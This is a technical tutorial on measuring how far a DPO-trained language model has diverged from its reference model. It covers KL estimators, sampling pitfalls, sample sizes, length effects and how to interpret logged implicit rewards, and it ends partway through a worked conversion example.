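# Measuring how far a DPO-trained model has moved from its reference model

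## What divergence means in a DPO run, and why the loss does not report it

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers that people, or other models, have compared. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed it as a more direct way to achieve the aim of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers as human raters would, and then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's scores. DPO uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning, and trains on a fixed dataset much as supervised learning does. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it.

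A DPO run starts with two identical copies of a language model, which has usually already been through supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Developers freeze one copy, the reference policy π_ref, and train the other, the policy π_θ, where θ stands for its adjustable parameters. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term, and here it means the model treated as a probability distribution over whole responses y to a prompt x. Each training example is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win" and l for "lose").

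Training has to move the policy away from the reference for the policy to learn anything. But a preference dataset covers only a small part of what a language model can write, and the further the policy drifts, the less evidence the dataset gives about its output. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to limit the drift in RLHF: the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. The derivation of DPO starts with a penalty on this drift, but the training loop never computes the penalty.

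### From a KL penalty to a loss without one

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, an average of the log of the ratio between two probabilities. RLHF maximises the average reward minus a multiple of that divergence:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ‖π_ref)

Here r is the reward, E is the average over prompts from the dataset and responses sampled from the policy, and β is a positive coefficient that sets how strongly drift from the reference model is penalized.

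For a given reward this problem has an exact solution. Lambert reaches it by rewriting the objective as the KL divergence between the policy and a certain target distribution, plus a term that the policy cannot affect. That divergence is smallest, at zero, when the policy and the target coincide, so the optimal policy is the target itself:

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The divisor Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation.

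The last step reads this formula backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives

r(x, y) = β · [log π_opt(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

DPO puts the policy in the place of π_opt and inserts this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which y_w beats y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)). The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Both responses answer the same prompt, so log Z(x) cancels, and the negative log-probability of the recorded preference is the DPO loss:

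loss = −log σ( β · [log π_θ(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_w|x)] − β · [log π_θ(y_l|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)] )

Each square bracket is a log-ratio, the log-probability of a whole response under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference. A response's implicit reward is β times its log-ratio. The implicit reward margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's, and the loss on any given pair depends only on this margin.

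The KL term dropped out at the second step. In the objective it was an average over responses sampled from the policy, but the closed-form solution maximises the objective analytically, so no program has to. Cancelling Z(x) then removed the last quantity that involved responses outside the pair. The original DPO code, which Lambert reproduces, computes the loss from four log-probabilities, those of the chosen and rejected responses under each of the two models. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit, present only through the reference model.

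The same DPO loss can correspond to very different shifts from the reference model. Take β = 0.1 and a pair whose chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and whose rejected response has one of −3. The margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, down from 0.69 at the start of training, when the two models are identical and every log-ratio is zero. Log-ratios of −8 and −13 give the same margin and loss, but the policy now gives both responses far less probability than the reference does. The missing probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and the loss does not depend on what those responses are.

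### The two directions of KL, and their units

KL divergence is not symmetric, and the direction determines which model has to generate the text. Reverse KL, KL(π_θ‖π_ref), is the mean log-ratio over responses sampled from the policy. Forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π_θ), is minus the mean log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) points out that measuring reverse KL requires fresh samples from the current policy, whereas forward KL needs only samples from the reference, which can be collected once and reused. The RLHF objective penalises reverse KL, and "KL" without a qualifier means that direction.

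Reverse and forward KL also react to different changes. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes reverse KL as penalising a policy for putting probability where the reference puts little, and forward KL as penalising it for withdrawing probability from where the reference puts much. Suppose there are only two possible responses, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5. If the policy has shifted to 0.99 and 0.01, reverse KL is 0.64 and forward KL is 1.61. If the policy dropped the second response altogether, reverse KL would rise only to 0.69, while forward KL would be infinite.

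The responses in a preference dataset may come from neither the policy nor the reference model. According to Lambert, the preference data for the language models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 pairs chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B with rejected responses from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The average log-ratio over such responses is a real property of the policy, but it is not a KL divergence in either direction.

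With natural logarithms, all these quantities are measured in nats. At a log-ratio of 1 nat, the policy is about 2.7 times as likely as the reference to produce the response; at 3 nats, it is about 20 times as likely. A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments in which a model writes, so its log-ratio is also a sum over tokens. A whole-response KL therefore tends to grow with length, and some authors divide it by the number of tokens.

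Published KL figures are easy to misread because some are totals for a whole response and others are per token. On TL;DR, a task of summarising Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, Song and colleagues measured a KL of 44.90 nats per summary for a DPO-trained model with 1.4 billion parameters and 68.95 for one with 2.8 billion. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) reports 0.83 per token for a setting discussed below. Spread over 53 tokens, 44.90 nats comes to 0.85 per token, which is close to Kruzhilov's figure, though it would be higher if the summaries were shorter.

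The choice between summing and averaging log-probabilities over tokens also matters inside the DPO loss, which uses sums. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists averaging as a common DPO pitfall because it changes the implicit length penalty. For responses of 100 tokens, averaging divides each log-ratio by 100, so a β of 0.1 has the same effect as a β of 0.001 on summed log-probabilities.

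### Why β does not set the divergence

The divergence has to be measured because β alone does not determine it. Lambert comes close to saying that it does. On his account, DPO steps towards the exact optimum for a given β, so β explicitly sets the KL distance. But this describes the optimum, which a run may not reach, and even there β sets the distance only if the rewards are fixed. The formula for π_opt contains r/β, so the KL of the optimum also depends on how strong the preferences in the data are. If the data always favour one side, there may be no finite optimum. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observe that when chosen and rejected responses are perfectly separable, DPO's logistic loss keeps pushing the difference between their log-ratios towards infinity, whatever the value of β. They also find that the regularisation from a DPO-style loss,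 which acts through the dataset's responses, generally differs from the KL penalty of the original objective.

Part of the confusion arises because β has two roles. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes its role in the objective, where it multiplies the KL penalty, from its role in the DPO loss, where it scales the difference between two log-ratios on a pair from the dataset. Authors disagree even about the sign of its effect. A smaller β is usually said to let the policy move further, but *SP^2DPO* (2026) associates smaller values with softer updates and tighter anchoring to the reference. Both views have some support, because a smaller β permits larger log-ratios at the optimum, but β also multiplies the gradient during training. If Δ is the chosen log-ratio minus the rejected one, the derivative of the loss with respect to Δ is −β · σ(−βΔ), which is −β/2 at the start of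 training, so halving β halves the first update.

Kruzhilov tested how this affects the distance reached, training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the HelpSteer3 preference data with plain stochastic gradient descent and a fixed learning rate, at four values of β with five random seeds each. The final KL was 0.54 per token at β = 0.01 and rose to 0.83 at β = 0.002, as the usual reading predicts. At β = 0.0005, where the usual reading predicts the largest movement, the policy barely moved from the reference. A simple model explains this rise and fall. If training effectively stops once the gradient falls below some tolerance τ, then Δ ends up at (1/β) · log(β/τ − 1). As β increases, this value rises from zero at β = 2τ (below which training never starts) to a peak near β = 4.6τ, then declines.

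The effect in this single-author preprint should matter little in an ordinary configuration. The peak lies near β = 0.003, far below the range of 0.05 to 0.5 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends for tuning, and adaptive optimizers such as AdamW, which rescale their own updates, partly mask the effect. At more usual settings, β changes the KL in the expected direction. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes at seven values of β and found that the final KL clearly depended on β. They also found that the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, reached much higher KL than the larger ones under the same settings, and that KL rose almost continuously during an epoch. So β helps to rank runs that are otherwise alike, but predicting the KL in nats also requires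 knowing the model, the data, the learning rate and the number of steps.

The loss also does not help in comparing runs with different β, because a loss of 0.47 on a pair corresponds to a log-ratio difference of 5 nats at β = 0.1 and 50 nats at β = 0.01.

### What RLHF can log along the way

In RLHF, the policy writes responses throughout training for the reward model to score. The standard recipe, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, subtracts β times each response's log-ratio from its reward. Because these log-ratios are already computed on responses sampled from the policy, averaging them over a batch gives a running estimate of the reverse KL with almost no extra computation.

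In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues trained PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12. For DPO they could vary only β. To compare the methods by KL, they evaluated each policy on a set of test prompts after every 100 training steps and computed its average whole-response KL on those prompts.

A DPO run generates no responses unless someone adds a generation step. It may not have the reference model loaded either. Lambert notes that developers can compute the reference's log-probabilities for the whole dataset beforehand, which halves peak memory use. After that, the run cannot score a new response under the reference.

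Song and colleagues' method, Hybrid Preference Optimization, keeps the DPO loss and adds the missing term, a penalty on the reverse KL, measured on responses sampled from the policy during training. On TL;DR it reduced the KL from 44.90 to 27.07 nats for the smaller model and from 68.95 to 48.98 for the larger, with higher win rates for both. DPO's own regularisation had evidently left a good deal of avoidable drift. They also prove that RLHF with bounded rewards has a bounded reverse KL, a guarantee that DPO lacks when the reference model does not cover the space of responses.

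### Win rate, overoptimization and the measurements available

Divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and a large divergence can accompany better or worse answers. The usual check on quality is the held-out win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the policy's response to a fixed comparator's on prompts kept out of training. In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues used 256 such prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and the dataset's own summaries as the comparator. A win rate holds only for the judge, comparator and sampling settings used to measure it.

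In overoptimization, quality rises as the policy moves away from the reference, peaks, and then falls while the divergence keeps growing. Rafailov and colleagues found this pattern in DPO even though DPO has no separate reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy from some point in training) can lie on either side of the peak, and telling which side requires both its divergence and its win rate.

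The divergence can be measured in three ways. Sampled KL estimates the reverse KL in the original objective from responses that the checkpoint generates, scored under both models, so it requires extra generation. The standard training code already computes the second measurement, implicit rewards and the margin between them, from the four log-probabilities in the loss. The third is the policy's raw log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, which the same code computes before it subtracts the reference log-probabilities and scales by β. Implicit rewards and raw log-probabilities cover only responses already in the dataset, not those the trained policy would generate.

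## Estimating the KL divergence by sampling from a checkpoint

The reverse KL cannot be computed exactly, because it is an average over every response the policy could generate, and there are infinitely many (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025, *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*). An evaluator who can run both models can instead estimate it by drawing a few hundred responses from the policy and averaging their log-ratios.

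### The procedure

1. Choose prompts that the run did not train on, and keep the same prompts for every checkpoint.
2. Generate a response to each prompt from the checkpoint, at temperature 1 and without top-p or top-k truncation.
3. Run the policy and the reference over each prompt and response, and record the log-probability that each model gives to every response token, including the token that ends the response.
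4. Subtract the reference's log-probability from the policy's at each token, and add up the differences. The sum is the response's log-ratio.
5. Average the log-ratios over all the prompts.

With n prompts, the estimate is

KL ≈ (1/n) · Σ_i Σ_t [ log π_θ(y_it | x_i, y_i,<t) − log π_ref(y_it | x_i, y_i,<t) ]

where y_it is token t of the response to prompt i, and y_i,<t stands for the tokens before it. In their study of overoptimization, Rafailov and colleagues used the same 256 held-out prompts for KL and response length as for win rate, and sampled at temperature 1.0 with a limit of 512 tokens.

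Each checkpoint needs its own sample of responses. In principle, an evaluator could reuse responses from an earlier checkpoint with a formula from Amini and colleagues, which weights each response by its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. But each weight is a product of ratios, one per token, and Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comedy of Estimators* that these weights have high variance for long sequences. If a response's log-probability has risen by 10 nats since the earlier checkpoint, its weight is about 22,000, and it outweighs the rest of the sample.

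### Sampling settings that change the quantity measured

Temperature and truncation control how random the generated text is. A model computes a score, or logit, for each possible next token, divides the logits by the temperature, and converts the results into probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and at 0 (greedy decoding) the model always produces the most likely token. Truncation excludes unlikely tokens, either by keeping only the k most likely (top-k sampling) or by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p (top-p sampling). Generation software often applies some of these settings by default.

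If the responses come from some other distribution q, but the evaluator still scores them under π_θ and π_ref, the average log-ratio estimates KL(q‖π_ref) − KL(q‖π_θ), which can be larger or smaller than the true KL. For example, suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no". If the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives "yes" 0.8, the true KL is 0.19 nats, but greedy decoding produces only "yes", with a log-ratio of 0.47. If the reference gives "yes" 0.9 and the policy gives it 0.6, the true KL is 0.31 nats, but the log-ratio under greedy decoding is −0.41.

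An evaluator might prefer to measure the divergence at the sampling settings users will get, such as top-p of 0.9. To be consistent, they would have to truncate both models' distributions when scoring. The result will often be infinite, because the policy eventually produces a token that has zero probability under the truncated reference.

A length cap distorts the estimate less. The KL of a whole response is the sum of non-negative contributions from each token position, and a cap of 512 tokens leaves out the positions after the 512th. The estimate's expected value is therefore exactly the KL of the first 512 tokens, which cannot exceed the full KL. Responses that reach the cap should stay in the average as they are. Discarding them would bias the sample towards short responses, and adding an end token would score something the checkpoint did not generate. Recording the share of responses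 that reach the cap also helps, because if that share grows during training, the measured KL levels off while the full KL keeps rising.

### Templates, precision and the reading at step 0

Chat models take input with markup around each conversation turn, called a chat template. If the evaluator formats the prompt differently for the policy and the reference, the response usually becomes less likely under whichever model receives the unfamiliar format. When that model is the reference, the log-ratio rises for reasons unrelated to training. If both models receive the same template at scoring but the checkpoint generated the responses with a different one, the responses don't come from the distribution that the evaluator is scoring, as with a wrong temperature. Converting a response to text and back to tokens can cause a milder version of this problem, because several token sequences can spell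 the same text. Keeping the original token IDs avoids it.

Rounding matters because the log-ratio is a small difference between two large sums. Language models commonly run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with two to three significant digits of precision. Between 256 and 512, it can represent only even whole numbers. If a program keeps the running log-probability of a response in this format and the total has reached −300, adding a token with a log-probability of −0.5 leaves the total at −300. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers before computing log-probabilities, and summing those in 32 bits, fixes this. Both models' log-probabilities should also come from the same code, because fast generation software and training software can give slightly different values for the same model. A consistent discrepancy of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

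An evaluator can test the scoring at step 0, before the first update. The two models are still identical, so the estimate must be zero for any set of responses, apart from rounding. A clearly non-zero value means that the two sets of log-probabilities differ for some reason other than training. The evaluator may have loaded the wrong reference (such as the base model instead of the fine-tuned model from which the run started), formatted the prompts differently for the two models, or left on dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network. Subtracting the step-0 value from later estimates does not fix the problem, because the size of the error can change with the responses.

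This test does not catch sampling mistakes, because when the models are identical, the log-ratio is zero even for greedy text, truncated text, and text scored under a template that is wrong for both models. Entropy provides a separate check. The entropy of a next-token distribution is its average value of −log p, where p is a token's probability. If the responses come from the policy at temperature 1, the average of −log π_θ over the sampled tokens should match the average entropy at those positions, within sampling error. A lower temperature or a truncated distribution usually pushes the sampled average below the entropy, at step 0 as well as later.

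### How many prompts and how many responses

The plain average is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over repeated samples, but any single estimate can be far off. If each response answers a different prompt, the standard error is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by the square root of the number of responses. For example, with a standard deviation of 30 nats and 256 prompts, the standard error is 30/16, or about 1.9 nats, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.7 nats either side of the estimate. That is precise enough to distinguish a KL of 45 from one of 27, but not from one of 47. Halving the standard error requires four times as many prompts.

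Log-ratios vary for two reasons. Some prompts produce larger shifts than others, and different responses to the same prompt also have different log-ratios. Let σ_b be the standard deviation between the prompts' own KLs and σ_w the typical standard deviation among responses to one prompt. With n prompts and m responses to each, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_b² + σ_w²/m) / n

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the σ_w part. In the example above, the total variance is 30², or 900. Suppose 400 of this lies between prompts and 500 within them. Sampling four responses to each of the 256 prompts lowers the standard error from 1.9 to 1.4 nats, and sampling more could not lower it below 1.25. Spreading the same 1,024 responses over 1,024 different prompts gives 0.94. So when generation takes most of the compute and prompts are plentiful, it is better to sample one response per prompt.

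Comparing two checkpoints is easier than measuring either one if both answer the same prompts. For each prompt, the evaluator subtracts one checkpoint's log-ratio from the other's, then computes the standard error from these differences. A prompt on which both checkpoints have moved far adds little noise because most of its effect cancels. The confidence interval for a single checkpoint's KL still has to account for variation between prompts if the estimate is meant to apply to similar prompts in general.

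### Estimators with less noise

The true KL is never negative, but a single log-ratio can be, and so can the average of a small sample. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, described two alternatives that cannot be. Let r be the reference's probability for a response divided by the policy's, so that the ordinary log-ratio is −log r. Schulman calls this k1. His k2 is half its square, ½(log r)², which is never negative but is biased. His k3 is

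k3 = (r − 1) − log r

The ratio r averages exactly 1 over samples from the policy, so adding r − 1 to −log r doesn't change the mean. Adding it can reduce the noise because r − 1 tends to be high when −log r is low, so the two partly offset each other. Such a term is called a control variate. Schulman gives it a coefficient of 1, which guarantees that k3 is never negative, because log r never exceeds r − 1.

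A Rao-Blackwellized estimator, which Amini and colleagues propose for language models, reduces noise in another way. At each position in a sampled response, both models have a full probability distribution over the next token. The plain average uses only the token that happened to come up. Amini and colleagues compute the exact KL between the two next-token distributions, by summing over the whole vocabulary, and then add up these values along the response:

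Σ_t Σ_v π_θ(v | x, y_<t) · [ log π_θ(v | x, y_<t) − log π_ref(v | x, y_<t) ]

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. They prove that the result is unbiased and that its variance is never higher than the plain average's. It also cannot be negative, since each exact KL is at least zero. Randomness remains only in which responses the checkpoint generates, and so in which positions the sum visits.

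For example, if a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and the reference gives each answer a probability of 0.5 while the policy gives "yes" 0.8, the true KL divergence of the policy from the reference is 0.193 nats.

| Estimator | Value if "yes" comes up (80%) | Value if "no" comes up (20%) | Long-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio (k1) | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Half the squared log-ratio (k2) | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
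| Control variate with coefficient 1 (k3) | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.193 |

Schulman tested his estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal variance. When the true KL was 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k3. When the true KL was 0.5, k3's advantage was small, with a standard deviation of 1.7 times the KL compared with 2 times for k1. At that KL, k2 was biased by 25%. He concluded that k3 appeared to be strictly better than k2.

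Schulman's formulas allow the same calculation at higher divergences. Above a KL of roughly 0.6 nats, the ranking reverses and k3 is noisier than k1. At 2 nats, the standard deviation is 7.0 for k3 and 2.0 for k1, and at 10 nats it is about 22,000 for k3 and 4.5 for k1. The extra noise comes from the r in k3's formula, which grows exponentially as the log-ratio becomes more negative. DPO-trained models are often tens of nats from their reference, far outside the range Schulman tested.

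### The test on a DPO-trained GPT-2

Amini and colleagues compared the estimators on a DPO-trained model. Their reference model was GPT-2 fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. They drew several continuations for each training prompt, used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive of each pair, and trained on the resulting preferences. To test the estimators, they took 512 reviews from the evaluation set, used the first two to eight tokens of each as a prompt, and generated 4,000 responses per prompt.

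With one response per prompt, the plain average gave 6.76 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.16 over repeated draws. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator also gave 6.76, with a standard deviation of 0.11. Whole-response k3, with its coefficient of 1, gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. With ten responses per prompt, the standard deviations fell to 0.05, 0.03 and 0.79 respectively, but k3 still averaged 6.28.

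Amini and colleagues attribute the large spread of k3 to responses that the policy rarely produces but the reference favours. DPO had steered this policy towards positive reviews, but it occasionally produced a negative one that had been quite likely before training, which made r enormous. The effect was strongest for neutral and negative prompts, and they note that the variance of r can be unbounded for some prompts. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability in computing r. All the estimators used the same responses, and k3 differs from k1 only by r − 1, so a gap of −0.48 means that r averaged about 0.52 instead of the expected 1. Even without rounding error, a finite sample can produce an average this low if it misses the rarest responses, which contribute much of the average of r.

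With a better coefficient, k3 was safe to use but no better than the plain average. The coefficient that minimises the variance is the sum of the forward and reverse KL divided by the variance of r. When the variance of r is very large, this coefficient is close to zero and the estimator is nearly the plain average. Amini and colleagues estimated the best coefficient from 1,000 samples and obtained a KL estimate of 6.76 ± 0.16, the same as without a control variate.

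This failure only partly affects the version of k3 common in training software, which applies the formula to each token and adds up the results. Shah and colleagues treat the sum as an unbiased estimate of the whole-response KL, because each token's r averages 1 given the tokens before it. Summing also keeps small token-level differences from multiplying into a huge value. If each token in a 100-token response has a log-probability 0.3 nats higher under the reference than under the policy, the whole-response r is e^30, or about 10 trillion, and k3 is about as large. Applied token by token, k3 totals 5.0 nats. A single token can still inflate the estimate. One that the policy produces with a probability of 0.0005 and the reference with a probability of 0.5 adds about 992 nats when it is sampled.

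Because k3 is never negative, it can also hide mistakes. The token-level version is unbiased only when the tokens are sampled from the policy being scored, according to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library. On other tokens, k3 is still non-negative but estimates neither direction of KL. With the plain average, a clearly negative value on a large sample at least shows that something is wrong.

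The Rao-Blackwellized estimator is the best choice when the evaluator can get the full next-token distributions from both models. Amini and colleagues show that it doesn't change the computational complexity, because generating text already involves computing a score for every token in the vocabulary. The practical obstacle is memory. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a response of 500 tokens, the log-probabilities take up 300 megabytes per model in 32-bit numbers, so an evaluator would normally process the positions in batches and keep only the sums. Computing the plain average as well takes almost no extra computation and provides another check on the sampling settings, because the two estimates should agree within sampling error. In the greedy decoding example, the plain log-ratio was 0.47, while the exact KL at the same position was 0.19.

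The estimator helps less when more of the noise comes from differences between prompts. In this experiment it cut the variance by about half, as doubling the number of responses would. But Amini and colleagues kept their 512 prompts fixed, so the ± figures include only the variation among responses to the same prompt. A spread of 0.16 over 512 prompts implies a typical standard deviation of about 3.6 nats within a prompt. A fresh set of prompts would add the variation between prompts. In the earlier example, with variances of 400 between prompts and 500 within them, halving the 500 would lower the standard error for 256 prompts from 1.9 to 1.6 nats. When prompts differ a lot, using more of them helps more than changing the estimator.

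### What training libraries do with these estimators

Most recent work on KL estimators concerns reinforcement learning, where a library adds the estimate to the reward or the loss. The estimate's gradient then matters as much as its value. *KDRL* (2025), on combining reinforcement learning with distillation from a teacher model, points out that k3 has an unbiased value but a biased gradient when used as a loss, and that the reverse is true of k2.

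Shah and colleagues tested how this affects training by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with k1 or token-level k3 in either the reward or the loss. Training was stable with k1 in the reward, which gives an unbiased gradient. With k1 in the loss, the penalty's gradient averages zero, so it adds noise without restraining the policy, and some runs became unstable. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every penalty strength they tried. With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, training was stable, but the models did worse than those trained with k1 in the reward. For Qwen at a penalty coefficient of 0.05, the relative advantage of k1 in the reward averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on out-of-domain science questions.

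For diffusion language models, which do not generate text strictly from left to right, *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports that applying k3 to whole sequences made training unstable because its exponential term magnified fluctuations. The paper recommends k2, whose estimates and gradients stayed smooth.

k2 is still unsuitable for measuring a DPO checkpoint, because the measurement needs no gradient and k2's bias would be very large on whole responses. If the log-ratios average 45 nats with a standard deviation of 30, the KL divergence is 45 nats, but the mean of k2 is half of 45² + 30², or about 1,460 nats.

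How a library computes KL affects comparisons between a DPO checkpoint and the KL logged during a reinforcement learning run. Amini and colleagues note that the PPO code in some open-source libraries uses log-ratios computed under the slightly older policy that generated the responses. The expected value of that estimate is lower than the current policy's KL by the divergence between the current policy and the older one. This gap is small when each update is small. But the logged KL may also use the k3 estimator or be averaged per token, so it is safer to save a checkpoint from each run and measure both the same way.

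Amini and colleagues also found that their Rao-Blackwellized estimator was missing from the open-source RLHF libraries they surveyed, including TRL, trlX and OpenRLHF. It gave more consistent results than the plain estimator over five repeated runs when used for the gradient in RLHF training. They then trained 18 models with each estimator at various penalty strengths. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator produced 76% of the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL.

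### The effect of response length

A whole-response KL is a sum over tokens, so longer responses raise it even if the divergence per token stays the same. At 0.3 nats per token, the KL is 30 nats for 100-token responses and 45 nats for 150-token responses. This matters for DPO because DPO-trained models produce longer and longer responses as training goes on, as Rafailov and colleagues note, citing earlier work. A rising KL curve can therefore reflect longer responses, more divergence per token, or both.

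Rafailov and colleagues measured the connection with a linear regression on responses that each model generated for held-out prompts:

log-ratio of response i = γ · (length of response i) + error

The coefficient γ is the change in the log-ratio, in nats, associated with each additional token. They fitted it separately for each model size and checkpoint, and plotted R², the share of the variation in log-ratios that length explains. Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model than for those with 2.8 and 6.9 billion, and more at low KL budgets than at high ones for all three sizes. They hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity or a low KL budget extrapolates from simple features of the preference data, such as length. They give no values for γ, so the regression does not supply a standard correction for length, but an evaluator can fit the same line to a checkpoint's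 own responses without further sampling.

The remedy is to report the mean length and the KL per token next to the whole-response KL. There are two ways to average per token, and they can give very different results. Suppose one response has 10 tokens and a log-ratio of 10 nats, and another has 190 tokens and a log-ratio of 38 nats. Dividing total nats by total tokens gives 48/200, or 0.24 nats per token. Averaging the two responses' rates, 1.0 and 0.2, gives 0.6, because the short response counts as much as the long one. The advantage of dividing totals is that you can multiply the result by the mean length to recover the whole-response KL.

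KL per token can hide a large change in a few tokens of a long response. If DPO has changed only how a model begins its answers, adding 5 nats over the first ten tokens, a 500-token response averages 0.01 nats per token. The Rao-Blackwellized estimator produces a separate KL for every position. Plotting the average of these values against position shows whether the divergence is spread evenly or concentrated at the start.

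### Rare behaviour under a small KL

The KL is the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the trained policy, so a rare behaviour adds little to it, even if training has made that behaviour much more likely. Suppose the reference produces a certain kind of output once in 100,000 responses, and the trained policy produces it once in 100. The behaviour has become 1,000 times more likely, and its responses have log-ratios of about 6.9 nats, but they contribute only 0.01 × 6.9, or about 0.07 nats, to the KL.

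No realistic sample would reveal this behaviour in the average log-ratio. With a standard deviation of 30 nats, it would take more than 700,000 responses to reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect. The individual log-ratios would not reveal it either, because 6.9 nats is unremarkable among values spread over tens of nats. The 256 responses of a typical measurement would contain two or three examples on average, with about an 8% chance of containing none. Anyone worried about a particular behaviour has to look for it directly, by reading the responses or running a classifier over them, preferably using responses to prompts likely to provoke it.

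Song and colleagues make the same point in general form. A policy with a finite reverse KL cannot make any response infinitely likelier than under the reference, but they calculate that the ratio of the two probabilities can be as large as

exp( KL / π_θ(y|x) )

For a KL of 0.07 nats and a response to which the policy gives a probability of 0.01, this comes to e^7, or about 1,100, which matches the example. At a KL of 5 nats, the exponent is 500 and the formula sets no practical limit. Song and colleagues conclude that a bounded reverse KL does not guarantee a good policy, because an error in the learned reward that looks small on the reference's responses can become exponentially larger on the policy's. Their guarantee for RLHF therefore also assumes that no policy within the allowed KL makes any response more than a moderate number of times as likely as it is under the reference.

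Behaviour that the policy has lost is equally hard to detect. If the reference asks a clarifying question in 1% of its responses and the policy never does, the policy's samples contain no such questions to score. The policy's other responses are each about 1% more likely than under the reference, which adds only 0.01 nats to the KL.

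## Reading implicit rewards and log-probabilities in the training log

A DPO trainer scores every chosen and rejected response under both models to compute its loss, and it logs averages of those scores during training. The log therefore requires no extra computation, and under some conditions it contains an estimate of the forward KL. But its units depend on β and the software's settings, and it covers only responses in the dataset.

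### What DPO trainers record

Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page lists the metrics that TRL, its library for training language models after pretraining, records during DPO training and evaluation. According to Thinking Machines' *DPO guide*, the company's collection of training code, the Tinker cookbook, records most of the same metrics.

| Quantity, averaged over pairs | Name in TRL | Name in the Tinker cookbook | Unit |
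|---|---|---|---|
| DPO loss | loss | dpo_loss | none that converts to distance |
| Implicit reward of the chosen response | rewards/chosen | chosen_reward | β × nats |
| Implicit reward of the rejected response | rewards/rejected | rejected_reward | β × nats |
| Implicit reward margin | rewards/margins | margin | β × nats |
| Pairs whose chosen response has the higher implicit reward | rewards/accuracies | accuracy | share of pairs |
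| Policy's log-probability of the chosen response | logps/chosen | not listed | nats |
| Policy's log-probability of the rejected response | logps/rejected | not listed | nats |

Accuracy is the least useful metric for judging distance, because a pair with a margin of 0.001 counts as much as one with a margin of 10. TRL also logs the average entropy of the policy's next-token distributions, but it computes this on the dataset's tokens, so the logged value can't replace the previous section's entropy check on sampled text.

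Neither library lists a KL divergence among its DPO metrics. *Direct Preference Optimization (DPO)*, from the documentation of a third library, AReaL, describes β as a "KL penalty" but names only the loss, the two rewards, the accuracy and the margin as metrics.

Together AI, a company that runs fine-tuning jobs for customers, reports a KL divergence for DPO. Its *Preference fine-tuning* describes this as how far the trained model's output distribution has diverged from the reference model's, but doesn't state the direction or which responses the average covers. Customers can partly check this because Together AI returns the rewards of the chosen and rejected responses in the same output. They can average the two rewards, divide by β and reverse the sign. If the result matches the reported KL, the service is averaging log-ratios over the dataset's responses, and the figure is not a reverse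 KL.

### Converting rewards to nats

All these metrics are averaged over the responses in a batch. For the rewards, TRL's formula uses the probability of the whole response, so each log-ratio is a sum over the tokens in that response. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page states explicitly that DPO sums over tokens, while the related IPO loss averages over them. Dividing a logged reward by β therefore gives the mean whole-response log-ratio in nats.

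Suppose a run with β = 0.1 logs these rewards for a pair:

- The chosen reward is −1.2, so the chosen log-ratio is −1.2/0.1 = −12 nats.
- The rejected reward is −4.0, so the rejected log-ratio is −4.0/0.1 = −40 nats.
- The margin is −1.2 − (−4.0) = 2.8, which is a gap of 28 nats.
- The loss is −log σ(2.8) = 0.059.
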